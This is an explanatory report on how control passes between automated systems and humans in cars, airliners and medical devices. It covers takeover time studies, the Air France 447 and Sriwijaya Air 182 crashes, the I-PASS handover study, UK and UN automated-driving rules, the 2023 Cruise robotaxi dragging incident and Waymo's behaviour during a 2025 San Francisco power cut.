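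### From the first input to regained control

Researchers disagree about what counts as a driver's first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues use the usual thresholds of 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake travel. Azimi and colleagues accept 1 degree of steering, or 1% on either pedal. The same driver could have a shorter measured time under the second rule without responding any faster.

A driver can also touch the wheel before understanding the road. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) divides readiness into several parts, including watching the road, making sense of it, deciding to step in and handling the car, and notes that they develop at different rates. Hand movements are probably the least informative part. According to Liang and colleagues, two research groups found that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because much of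 the physical response is reflex.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured what happens on real roads after a driver takes over from Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and kept 6,206 in which the driver went on following the lane or the car ahead. Of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, 65.6% began while the assistance was still on, typically less than a tenth of a second before it switched off.

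The danger often kept growing after the assistance switched off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one in front at that moment. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Across the 2,031 cases, the median time until the conflict ended was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of the conflicts had not ended within five seconds.

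Part of this delay is physical. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, the time to collision starts to rise only when the driver's car is decelerating faster than the car ahead by more than *c*²/*s*. For a 40 m gap closing at 10 m/s, the difference in deceleration has to exceed 2.5 m/s². A light touch on the brake counts as a takeover, but the time to collision keeps falling.

The 1.2 seconds is the low point of an average curve and should not be used as a reaction time. These drivers had also chosen when to intervene, so most were presumably watching the road. A driver who looks up from a film after a takeover request would probably need longer to bring the car under control.

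Azimi and colleagues studied the same stage in a simulator, where 38 drivers with an average age of 28 each took over in six situations. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car in the left lane. Before the request to take over, drivers held a conversation, did a memory test or had no other task. The researchers measured each manoeuvre from the driver's first input until the driver had stopped, changed lane or passed the hazard. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable with pedestrians than with the crashed car. The conversation and memory test had smaller effects on how people drove.

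Some of that difference may come from the measure, since a driver who has to stop for a pedestrian needs longer to finish than one who steers around a parked wreck. The simulator also recorded vehicle data only once a second, which is coarse for events that last a few seconds. The result still suggests that a budget based only on what the driver was doing would leave out much of what makes a takeover hard.

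The time added after the first input is therefore a separate choice. Liang and colleagues call this time the takeover buffer and write the time budget as takeover time plus buffer. In one experiment they review, which tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that met the target for collisions. For each of ten studies, Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover time from the time budget the study recommended. The resulting buffers averaged 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

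That average may be misleading. Nine of the studies in their table compared several budgets, and six of those recommended the longest one they had tried. Such a result can show that 7 seconds was better than 4, for example, but not that 7 was enough. One study's recommendation of 15 seconds also raises the average considerably. Without it, the average buffer would be 5.3 seconds.

### Why drivers use more time when they have it

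In the within-study comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, drivers with a longer time budget took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to respond, probably because takeover time reflects motivation as well as ability. A driver with a minute to spare can finish a sentence, check the mirrors and then take the wheel. The 19.8-second mean under the 60-second countdown is therefore weak evidence of how fast those drivers could have responded.

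The time budget affects how a designer should read the experiments. Takeover times measured under a long budget may overstate what drivers need, while those from a short budget may include people who took the wheel before they were ready. Liang and colleagues report that tight budgets can lead to overreactions and poor control.

A longer time budget also adds less margin than it seems to. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, raising the budget from 5 to 7 seconds raised the mean takeover time from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds, so the time left after the first input grew by only 1.2 seconds. Takeover time does not keep rising with the budget, however. Wu and colleagues tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and found a mean takeover time of 3.47 seconds at 11 but 3.08 at 15.

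### From simulators to roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. Simulator fidelity made no significant difference to takeover time, but this is weak evidence about takeover times on real roads, because the researchers grouped those five studies with 40 that used moving simulators.

Takeovers were faster on the road than in simulators. Favarò and colleagues collected data on 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, from which Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. But the people in the manufacturers' test cars were probably there to supervise the system, which makes them a poor guide to a commuter who has stopped paying attention. Their faster times therefore don't show that simulators exaggerate the problem.

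Laboratory times may also be too short for ordinary drivers because participants know that a request is coming and often face several in an hour. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. A driver who gets two requests a year has neither advantage. Drivers can also take longer when nothing is urgent. Wang and Zhou cite work by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

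The comparisons between conditions probably carry over to real roads better than the absolute times do. For example, drivers on a real motorway very likely respond faster to an audible request than to a silent one. Setting a limit in seconds requires months of data from the drivers who will use the system, including every failure to respond.

### Predicting whether the driver is ready

Since drivers differ so much, a car could estimate how long its driver will need at that moment and set the time budget to match. Liang and colleagues favour this approach and compare the signals it could use. They rate data on the road situation and readings from the steering and pedals as widely validated, and heart rate and similar measures as emerging. Their review is inconsistent on gaze, describing visual attention as ready for deployment in the text but listing it as emerging in the table.

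*Steering through Time* (2026), which combines data collected over time with a simulator experiment, measures readiness as the time to the driver's first observable input. A model trained on that measure could accurately predict when the driver's hands will reach the wheel but still be wrong about whether the driver has seen a pedestrian. The findings of Azimi and colleagues suggest that the model would also need data on what the hazard is, as well as on how busy the driver has been.

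Wang and Zhou tried to predict takeovers from how the assisted car approached the one ahead. They fitted a model to how people brake and measured how much faster the car was closing the gap than the model predicted. This measure slightly raised the score for predicting an imminent takeover, from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even an accurate prediction does not increase the distance to the hazard. If the car learns of the closed lane at 450 m and predicts that its driver needs 14 seconds, the inequality fails at 30 m/s. The car can slow down, as in the earlier example, or start the fallback without waiting for the driver to be ready. The prediction is more useful before any hazard appears, because the car can then choose a speed that suits a driver who is slow to take over, or prompt the driver to pay attention.

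### The cost of asking earlier

The evidence so far favours long budgets, but a serious objection is that they would lead to unnecessary requests. To give a driver 30 seconds at 30 m/s and still be able to stop at 3 m/s², the car needs warning of the problem 1,050 m ahead, roughly ten times the sensor range that Regulation No. 157 requires at that speed. It would have to rely on forecasts, and some of them would be wrong. For example, stationary traffic a kilometre away may be moving again by the time the car arrives. Drivers who get many unnecessary requests may stop responding promptly.

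A correct request can cause the same trouble if it comes too soon. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts, who warn that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm because they see nothing wrong yet. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the overall relationship is an inverted U, in which results improve as the time budget grows and then slowly get worse. The decline they describe is mostly in comfort and efficiency, and in one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

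The objection has little force for planned events. The location of a car's exit, for example, is known in advance, so the car can give a minute's notice without risking a false forecast. The objection is stronger for unplanned events, especially under Regulation No. 157, which ends a transition demand only when the driver takes over or the fallback starts. A car that issues a demand on a mistaken forecast therefore cannot withdraw it, and if the driver ignores the demand, the car will begin to stop on a motorway for no reason.

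An uncertain forecast is better used to give the driver advance notice without a countdown, which works like York's soft limit. The car could signal that it may need help in the next kilometre and slow down a little, then issue the transition demand only once the need is certain. If the forecast is wrong, the driver has looked up unnecessarily and the car carries on. Too many such notices would also teach drivers to ignore them, so the manufacturer would need to track how often a notice leads to a real demand.

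## What the human is told, and how acceptance is confirmed

The AI releases control and the human accepts it in separate acts, so a handover can leave a car with nobody in control, or with two controllers working against each other. The likelihood of each failure depends mostly on what triggers the release.

### What makes the AI let go

The simplest rule is to release control as soon as anyone requests a handover. This is sensible when the human makes the request, because a nurse who presses "manual" is already at the pump. When the AI makes the request, there may be nobody at the bedside, and the pump would have no controller until the nurse arrived.

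When an airliner's autopilot can no longer rely on its inputs, it disconnects and sounds a warning, without waiting for a pilot to confirm taking control. Europe's certification rule CS 25.1329 and its guidance, AMC No. 1 to CS 25.1329, call for a quick-disconnect control for each pilot and a warning that both pilots can see, hear and tell apart from every other alert. Neither calls for the pilots to confirm anything. Airliners can usually manage without confirmation because two trained pilots sit at the controls and an aircraft in steady cruise, unlike a car in a bend, tends to hold its path for a few seconds with nobody touching it.

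A system that releases control on any input from the human, such as a push on the brake, hands over control with almost no gap, and in an emergency nobody has to request the transfer first. But accidental input can also trigger the transfer. A driver who reaches for a dropped phone and knocks the wheel could switch off the automated steering without noticing. UN Regulation No. 157 therefore requires a steering input to exceed a threshold of force and duration before it overrides the system.

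With positive acceptance, the AI keeps control until the human shows they are ready to take over, as well as touching the controls. Under Regulation No. 157, a driver who responds to a transition demand by taking hold of the wheel gets control once the system has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by checking where they are looking. The AI must be able to keep operating in the meantime, which may not be possible if it has lost its sensors. Acceptance also has to be hard to give absent-mindedly, because a nurse who silences dozens of alarms in a shift may press "accept" just as automatically.

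A design can combine these rules, as Regulation No. 157 roughly does. Positive acceptance suits a handover that the AI starts. When the human starts it, immediate release on a firm input is better, because a driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a pedestrian should not have to pass an attention check first.

### How pilots pass control to each other

Pilots use a spoken protocol for the same exchange. In the version the US Federal Aviation Administration teaches, the pilot giving up control says, "You have the flight controls." The other answers, "I have the flight controls," and the first pilot repeats the opening words. The first pilot keeps flying until the other answers, so that someone is always in control. The repetition confirms that the first pilot has let go and that the two aren't both flying the aircraft.

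The protocol works only if both pilots keep to it. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. At 2:11:37, less than three minutes before the crash, the copilot who was not flying said "controls to the left" and took priority over the other pilot's sidestick. His colleague took priority back almost at once without saying anything. About two minutes later, both pilots moved their sidesticks at the same time. The A330's computers add simultaneous inputs together unless one pilot presses a priority button, so neither pilot gets the response he expects. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, read the silent takeover as a sign that the division of work between them had broken down.

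### Air France 447: a warning without a cause

The first handover of control on that flight had gone smoothly. At 2:10:05, in cruise at about 35,000 feet, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which sets engine power. The copilot in the right-hand seat immediately said "I have the controls". Less than a minute later, his inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe flight limits.

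Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, so the automation disconnected. The crew saw only that the autopilot and autothrust were off and that the flight controls had changed to a mode with fewer protections. According to the BEA's final report, published in July 2012, they received no message that the computers had rejected the speed measurements.

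The missing message is only part of the explanation, because the crew partly identified the problem without it. At 2:10:16 the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds". But neither man called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which relies on pitch and thrust, and neither had practised it at high altitude. A message naming the cause could have led them straight to the procedure, but they might not have followed it, since crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply it.

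Other signals made the situation harder to understand. One chime sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the main stall warning. Messages on the systems display replaced one another quickly, and reading them took attention away from the flight path. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to pitch and bank, disappeared and then came back on its own in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the pilot likely tried to follow it. A system that has handed over control because its data are bad should probably keep its advice off the screen until someone asks for it.

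The stall warning was still more misleading. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings it depended on as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up. When an alarm stops for lack of data, people can easily assume the danger has passed, so the display should show that there is no valid reading.

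### Sriwijaya Air 182: compensation that hid a fault

Air France 447 was in level cruise when its autopilot disconnected. A handover is harder when the automation has been masking a growing fault by compensating for it, because the aircraft, patient or plant looks normal until the automation disconnects or can no longer compensate. For example, the blood pressure device in FDA's guidance can hide a patient's decline.

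Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a Boeing 737-500, left Jakarta on 9 January 2021 and crashed into the sea about five minutes later, killing all 62 people on board. Its automation was conventional, not AI. As the aircraft climbed, the autothrottle commanded less power from both engines. Friction held the right thrust lever in place, so the autothrottle kept pulling the left one back to reach the selected speed. The uneven thrust made the aircraft roll left. The autopilot, which was flying a right turn, countered by turning the control wheel further and further to the right.

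The timeline below is based on the analysis by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, reproduced in AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021, lost height*. The lever positions come from *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*, and the disconnection times from the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The right lever stayed at about 46° throughout.

| Time (UTC) | Left thrust lever | Bank | Alert about the problem |
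|---|---|---|---|
| 07:38:40 | 47.5°, starting to move back | About 20° right | None |
| 07:39:19 | 35° | About 15° right | None |
| 07:39:40 | 22° | 15° right, with the wheel 19° to the right | None, though the autothrottle should have disconnected here |
| 07:39:48 | 17.6° | Wings level | None |
| 07:39:54 | About 13° | 7° left | None |
| Shortly before 07:40:05 | 9.3° | 37° left | "Bank angle" |
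| 07:40:05 | Still moving back | More than 45° left | Autopilot off |
| 07:40:10 | Idle | Nose more than 10° down | Autothrottle off |

The crew had asked for a right turn, and the automation had turned the wheel to the right. This looked like the turn they wanted, but much of it was countering the left engine's loss of thrust, and nothing explained this to the crew. When the alert came, it did not indicate a direction or a cause. The captain turned the wheel to the left, which steepened the bank. KNKT suggests that he may have taken the wheel's position to mean that the aircraft was rolling too far to the right.

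The autopilot disconnected because the captain briefly pressed a trim switch on his control wheel. The wheel returned to the centre, and the right roll command that had been opposing the thrust disappeared. Releasing control on any input is dangerous when the automation is holding a large correction, because a small touch removes all of it.

The aircraft had a monitor for this fault. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration had ordered new autothrottle computers for this family of 737s, because split thrust levers could make the aircraft bank too far. The new computers would disconnect the autothrottle if the engines' thrust differed and the autopilot needed large control inputs to hold its target bank angle. The monitor measured those inputs from the spoilers, panels on the wing that help the aircraft roll, which had to be deflected by at least 2.5°. Boeing calculated from the control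 wheel's position that the spoilers had reached 3.7° by 07:39:40, but the autothrottle didn't disconnect until 30 seconds later.

KNKT could not prove why, but thought the spoiler signal had probably read too low. If the signal was invalid, the monitor's logic treated the spoilers as past the threshold, but it could not detect a reading that was plausible and wrong. The airline had never checked the sensor's adjustment because no event had required it.

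Peter Lemme, an avionics engineer, argues in Satcom Guru's *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (2022) that a disconnection at 07:39:40 would have left the autopilot enough roll authority to keep control. This is plausible because the left lever would have stopped moving, so the imbalance would have stopped growing. The crew would still have had to find the split levers and correct them.

KNKT also faulted the pilots' monitoring. The levers, engine instruments and attitude display all showed the problem, and the pilots had time to look. But monitoring had already proved unreliable on this aircraft. In the seven earlier thrust splits in its recorded data, no pilot noticed the levers until another indication drew attention to them. According to Satcom Guru, in five of the seven the lever freed itself and the crew never knew. In simulator sessions after the crash, pilots also missed the split until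 they scanned the engine readings.

### Reporting effort before the limit

An automated system should report how much of its control authority it is using while it still has some in reserve. A passage in AMC No. 1 to CS 25.1329, nicknamed "bark before bite", recommends considering an alert when an autopilot holds a sustained roll command, because the command may be masking ice on a wing, a fuel imbalance or uneven thrust. The pilots can then take over before the autopilot reaches its limit. The passage came too late for the design of the 737-500.

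By 07:39:19 on flight 182, the gap between the levers had reached 11°, and the aircraft was still banked to the right as the crew had asked. An alert set at 10° would have given them at least 46 seconds before the autopilot disconnected. That threshold is chosen with hindsight, so an airline would have to find out how often the levers differ by 10° on uneventful flights before relying on it.

The right threshold depends on how quickly the effort is growing. Suppose an insulin pump has raised its rate from 3 to 7 units an hour over two hours to keep blood sugar on target, and its maximum is 10. If the rate keeps rising at that pace, the pump will reach its maximum in 90 minutes. If it takes the nurse 30 minutes to arrive, find the reason and change the treatment, the alert has to come by the time the rate reaches 9. An alarm based only on blood sugar would not sound during those 90 minutes,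 because the pump would still be keeping blood sugar on target.

High control effort is often justified. An autopilot makes large corrections every few seconds in turbulence, and an insulin pump makes large corrections after a meal. Alerting on every peak would produce the nuisance alerts that the European guidance warns against. Alerting only when the effort lasts and pushes in one direction avoids many of these, but the warning comes later when a fault develops fast.

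### What the handover message should contain

The person taking over needs to know the current condition, its trend, what the AI was doing, why it stopped, what is still pending and how much time is left. A message for the insulin pump, with invented figures, might read:

| Item | Message |
|---|---|
| Current condition | Blood sugar 6.4 mmol/L |
| Trend | Falling by 0.08 a minute |
| What the AI was doing | Raised insulin from 3 to 5 units an hour since noon, now holding at 5 |
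| Why it stopped | Tube feed stopped at 13:50, and the software cannot adjust for this |
| Pending | Insulin already given is still acting; blood test due at 14:20 |
| Time left | Reduce the rate by 14:15 |

A report of the current condition can mislead if it omits the trend. The captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit from a rest break at about 2:11:42. The altitude was about 35,000 feet, close to what it had been when he left, but the aircraft had climbed to 38,000 feet and was now falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. The BEA concluded that he would have had to question them about the sequence of events to diagnose the problem, and there was no time for that.

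If the system can identify the faulty part, it should name it when it gives its reason for stopping. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Safety recommendation no. 594* (2023) describes a Learjet 45 at 40,000 feet whose pilots got an alert that the autopilot had failed. The alert did not indicate how the aircraft would behave in manual flight. When the pilots switched to manual flight, as the checklist required, the aircraft went into a jerky roll to the left. They noticed that the spoilers were not following their commands, and the rolling stopped when they pulled a circuit breaker to switch the spoiler function off.

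A nurse with 15 minutes can read all six lines, but a driver with ten seconds should get the action first ("Brake: lane closed ahead"), with the rest available later. The University of York's guidance also covers whether a clinician needs a second opinion or a more senior colleague before acting. If so, the message should go to both people at once, because calling the senior colleague takes up part of the same 15 minutes.

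### The I-PASS study

The best evidence that a structured message helps comes from handovers between doctors. I-PASS, a checklist for handing over patients at the end of a shift, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor summarises what they heard, asks questions and restates the main tasks.

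Starmer and colleagues, in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), tested it in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. They compared the months before and after the programme, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

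The study had no control group, so other changes in the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. However, unpreventable harm hardly changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions, which counts against that explanation. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation with feedback and a campaign to change habits, so the checklist may account for only part of the improvement.

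Starmer and colleagues studied handovers between people, and their figures should not be applied to handovers from an AI. A doctor going off shift can see that a colleague looks puzzled and can answer a question nobody foresaw, whereas software mostly passes on what its designer thought to include. A handover of two and a half minutes is also acceptable at a bedside but far too long in a car.

The receiver's summary is the step most worth borrowing. The copilot who said "I have the controls" on Air France 447 accepted control clearly and promptly, without understanding why he had been given it. Positive acceptance confirms who is in charge, and a summary also tests whether that person has understood. A pump could approximate this by having the nurse choose the next action (lower the rate, keep it or stop) before it releases control, instead of just pressing "accept". Nobody has shown that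 this works as well as talking to a colleague, and the nurse would need a way to skip it in an emergency.

### The record

Most recorders, unlike York's audit log, are meant for investigators. Regulation No. 157 requires a car to record when the system is switched on or off, issues a transition demand, begins an emergency manoeuvre or starts its fallback. The entry for a demand includes the type of cause, such as a planned event or a system failure. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to one second.

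Such a list can establish who had control, but it doesn't help a driver who has just looked up. It contains nothing about the lane ahead, and its entries are in chronological order rather than order of importance. The systems display on Air France 447 was designed for the crew but had a similar fault. It showed numerous messages as the failures occurred, and none of them helped the pilots identify the airspeed problem. A better design would draw the short message and the full log from the same data, so that they cannot contradict each other, and let the operator open the log once the situation is stable.

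The flight recorders in both crashes also left gaps. Flight 182's recorder did not store the spoiler position, so Boeing had to calculate it, and KNKT could only infer what the monitor had read. Air France 447's recorder stored the speed displayed on the left side, but the pilot flying sat on the right. A handover log should therefore include what the human saw and the inputs to whatever decides when to hand over.

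Even a complete log doesn't help if nobody reads it. Maintenance staff had recorded 65 autothrottle problems on the Sriwijaya aircraft since 2013 and responded to nearly half of them by cleaning the electrical connectors, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). They cleaned them again in the week of the crash. Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021* describes a repair on 5 January after which the system passed its self-test. Two days later, a crew noticed a fuel imbalance, found the split levers, evened them out and re-engaged the autothrottle, but did not report the problem.

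Ten months before the crash, the same captain had been in command when a thrust split rolled the aircraft up to 41° to the left. Nobody reported that event either. The recorded data showed it, but the airline analysed only a small share of its flights. Under University of York guidance, hospitals should recognise when a handover has led to an incident or near miss, and review what it implies for their safety case. Judging by flight 182, that review cannot depend on people reporting such events, so the software should flag them.

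### Who answers in law during the transition

The same record may determine who is legally responsible. Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car (the "user-in-charge") is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives while an authorised system is driving, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The company behind the system (the "authorised self-driving entity") answers to the regulator for how the car drives. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in effect in the second half of 2027.

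A transition demand starts a transition period, which the Act requires to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The car must continue to drive safely and legally until the period ends. The user's immunity lasts until they take control or the period ends, whichever comes first.

Legal responsibility can therefore pass to someone who has not accepted control. If the user sleeps through the demand, the immunity ends on schedule even though only the software is controlling the car. The rule gives people a strong reason to respond, and a driver who ignores a clear warning arguably deserves some of the blame. But the rule can't ensure a response, and the Act also requires that the car be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. Compensation for people injured in a crash depends less on when the immunity ends. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles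 Act 2018, the car's insurer generally has to compensate them if the car was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Timestamps accurate to one second may not show who was driving if control changed just before a crash. The operator in Tempe took control 0.02 seconds before the impact. A log that rounds to the second could show her takeover and the collision at the same moment, or even in the wrong order, so a prosecutor would need a finer record.

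## What happens when nobody takes over

If a driver sleeps through the whole transition demand, Regulation No. 157 requires the software to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which the United Nations defines as an automatic procedure aimed at minimising risks in traffic.

### From the unanswered request to the stop

In the simplest version, the car slows down in its lane with its hazard lights on and stops there. Some systems can also change lanes during the manoeuvre. The regulation's examples of stopping places include the car's own lane, the slowest lane, the hard shoulder and an emergency lane. The driver can take over at any point. If nobody does, the system switches off once the car has stopped, and the car stays where it is until a person acts.

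ISO 23793, an international standard for these manoeuvres, classifies them by how much control the car still has. In a straight stop, the car brakes but does not steer to follow its lane. In an in-lane stop, it brakes and follows the lane. In a road-shoulder stop, the car moves out of traffic before stopping, so it has to sense what is beside and behind it as well as ahead.

Losing the steering matters even on a gentle bend. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 112.5 m to stop. If the road curves with a radius of 1,000 m and the car goes straight on, its distance from the line it should have followed is roughly the square of the distance travelled divided by twice the radius:

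112.5² / (2 × 1,000) ≈ 6.3 m

A car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side in a lane 3.5 m wide. If it stops in a straight line, it starts to leave the lane after 41 m, or about a second and a half, and ends up almost two lanes away. A straight stop is therefore a last resort for a car that can no longer steer or find its lane.

An unconscious driver also needs help after the car stops. Mercedes-Benz designed Drive Pilot, which is approved under Regulation No. 157, to place an emergency call once the car is stationary and to unlock the doors for rescuers. The eCall equipment in new EU cars would not call automatically after a gentle stop, because it does so only when sensors detect a serious crash.

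### The least risk still available

The UK's standards body, BSI (2023), describes the minimal-risk condition as the goal of the fallback when a trip cannot be completed. Either a human driver or the automated system may bring the vehicle into this condition. The risk is minimal only relative to the other options that remain, and all of them may be bad.

Suppose a car loses its forward camera on a motorway at night, and help is 20 minutes away. In this invented example, a car stopped in a traffic lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious collision each minute. On the hard shoulder the chance is 1 in 20,000 a minute, but changing lanes to get there carries a 1 in 500 chance of a collision.

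| Option | Risk in reaching it | Risk during 20 minutes' wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Treated as zero | 2% | 2% |
| Stop on the shoulder | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The shoulder is clearly better. But if roadworks have closed it, stopping in the lane becomes the minimal-risk option, even though it carries a 1 in 50 chance of a serious collision. Stopping there is probably still better than driving on without a camera.

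Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how often such stops happen. One stop per million kilometres would add a serious collision every 50 million kilometres. One stop per 10,000 kilometres would add a serious collision every 500,000 kilometres, and the manufacturer would have to prevent the stops rather than refine the manoeuvre.

The two options would carry nearly the same risk if the road authority could close the lane within about two minutes. This is a good reason to call for help when the manoeuvre starts rather than after the car stops.

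### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in general. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes them as one set of technical requirements with two legal routes. Regulation No. 185 lets countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Countries write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law and can let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

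Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft and gave countries six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected entry into force roughly a month after publication, which was too early for this regulation.

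Both sets of rules separate features that need a fallback user, called ADSF-1, from those that don't, called ADSF-2. Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), which follows the engineering body SAE International, describes a fallback user as someone qualified to drive and receptive to both requests to take over and evident failures of the car. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023) adds that the person can step in within a time appropriate to their other permitted activities. A driver who has fallen asleep fits neither definition, and the ADSF-1 car must then manage without a human, as an ADSF-2 car always does.

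According to AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 system must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user is missing or doesn't respond, it must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition".

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed changes to the readiness check, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of UN vehicle documents. Instead of having to touch the steering wheel, the user would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and show an appropriate response to the handover. These changes fit the evidence from takeover studies, in which a hand on the wheel was a poor sign of whether the driver had understood the road.

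The same group wants the car to fall back directly when there is too little time for a handover, which would make the time budget's inequality part of the rules. The group would also let the software retake full control from a user who is not driving safely. This could protect someone who has grabbed the wheel while half awake. But the software could also overrule a driver who is swerving around something its sensors have missed, so the proposal needs a strict test of what counts as unsafe.

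GlobalAutoRegs records that late amendments to the draft regulation replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of its tables. "Mitigated" is weaker than "minimal", since it requires only that the risk be lower than it would otherwise have been. The matching amendment to the global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same figure as in Regulation No. 157.

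Although the term is agreed, in September 2026 the UK still listed its definition as an open question, along with how to assess the risk and what the system must do for other people after it has stopped. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed that features of both types should aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that experts recommended dropping a passage of guidance because they had not fully explored how fallback differs between the two types.

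SAE pointed out a gap in the regulation's reporting requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that was necessary. They do not have to report when it reaches one in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define, or when it comes into conflict with other road users on the way. A car that stops across a junction could therefore be counted as a success in the statistics.

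Leaving badly placed stops out of in-service reports matters more under Regulation No. 185 than under Regulation No. 157. Japan's representative told the World Forum that the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and reports from vehicles in service, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. If those reports omit badly placed stops, an authority loses much of its ability to check whether the safety argument was right.

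A guidance and interpretation document dated 13 November 2026 went to the World Forum's session of 16 to 20 November. It covers definitions, failures, interactions with users and monitoring after sale, and is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspectors apply the rules consistently. Guidance can explain how to judge a stopping place, but an obligation to report a bad one would be firmer if it were in the regulation itself.

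### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi had nobody in the driving seat. It braked, struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

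Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the car's behaviour. According to their reports, published in January 2024, the fallback worked as designed but relied on a false description of the crash. The software was meant to move the car out of traffic after some collisions and keep it still after others. It classified this one as a side impact, so the car started to pull over. The software had also lost track of the woman, although one of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

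The pullover rule relied on the assumptions that other traffic was the main remaining danger and that the software had correctly identified what the car had hit. The first assumption is reasonable after a scraped door, but the second is weakest just after a collision, because a person can be too close to the car, or too far beneath it, for the sensors to locate. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

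Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. In the recall filing, it estimated that without the change, such a collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind, but driving off with a person underneath is much worse. After contact with a person, the car should therefore move only on positive evidence that nobody is underneath, and a lack of detections is not such evidence.

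Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the US road safety regulator, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The case shows that SAE's point about conflicts during the manoeuvre matters in practice, because the fallback did harm after the car had already stopped once.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to a large part of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Some driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped in the streets and stayed there, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

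A few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. They sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

Waiting for confirmation is sensible when one car meets one broken traffic light. The design relied on someone usually being free to answer, which is realistic if lights fail one at a time. In a power cut, many lights fail at once, so many cars send requests at the same time and there may not be enough people free to answer them.

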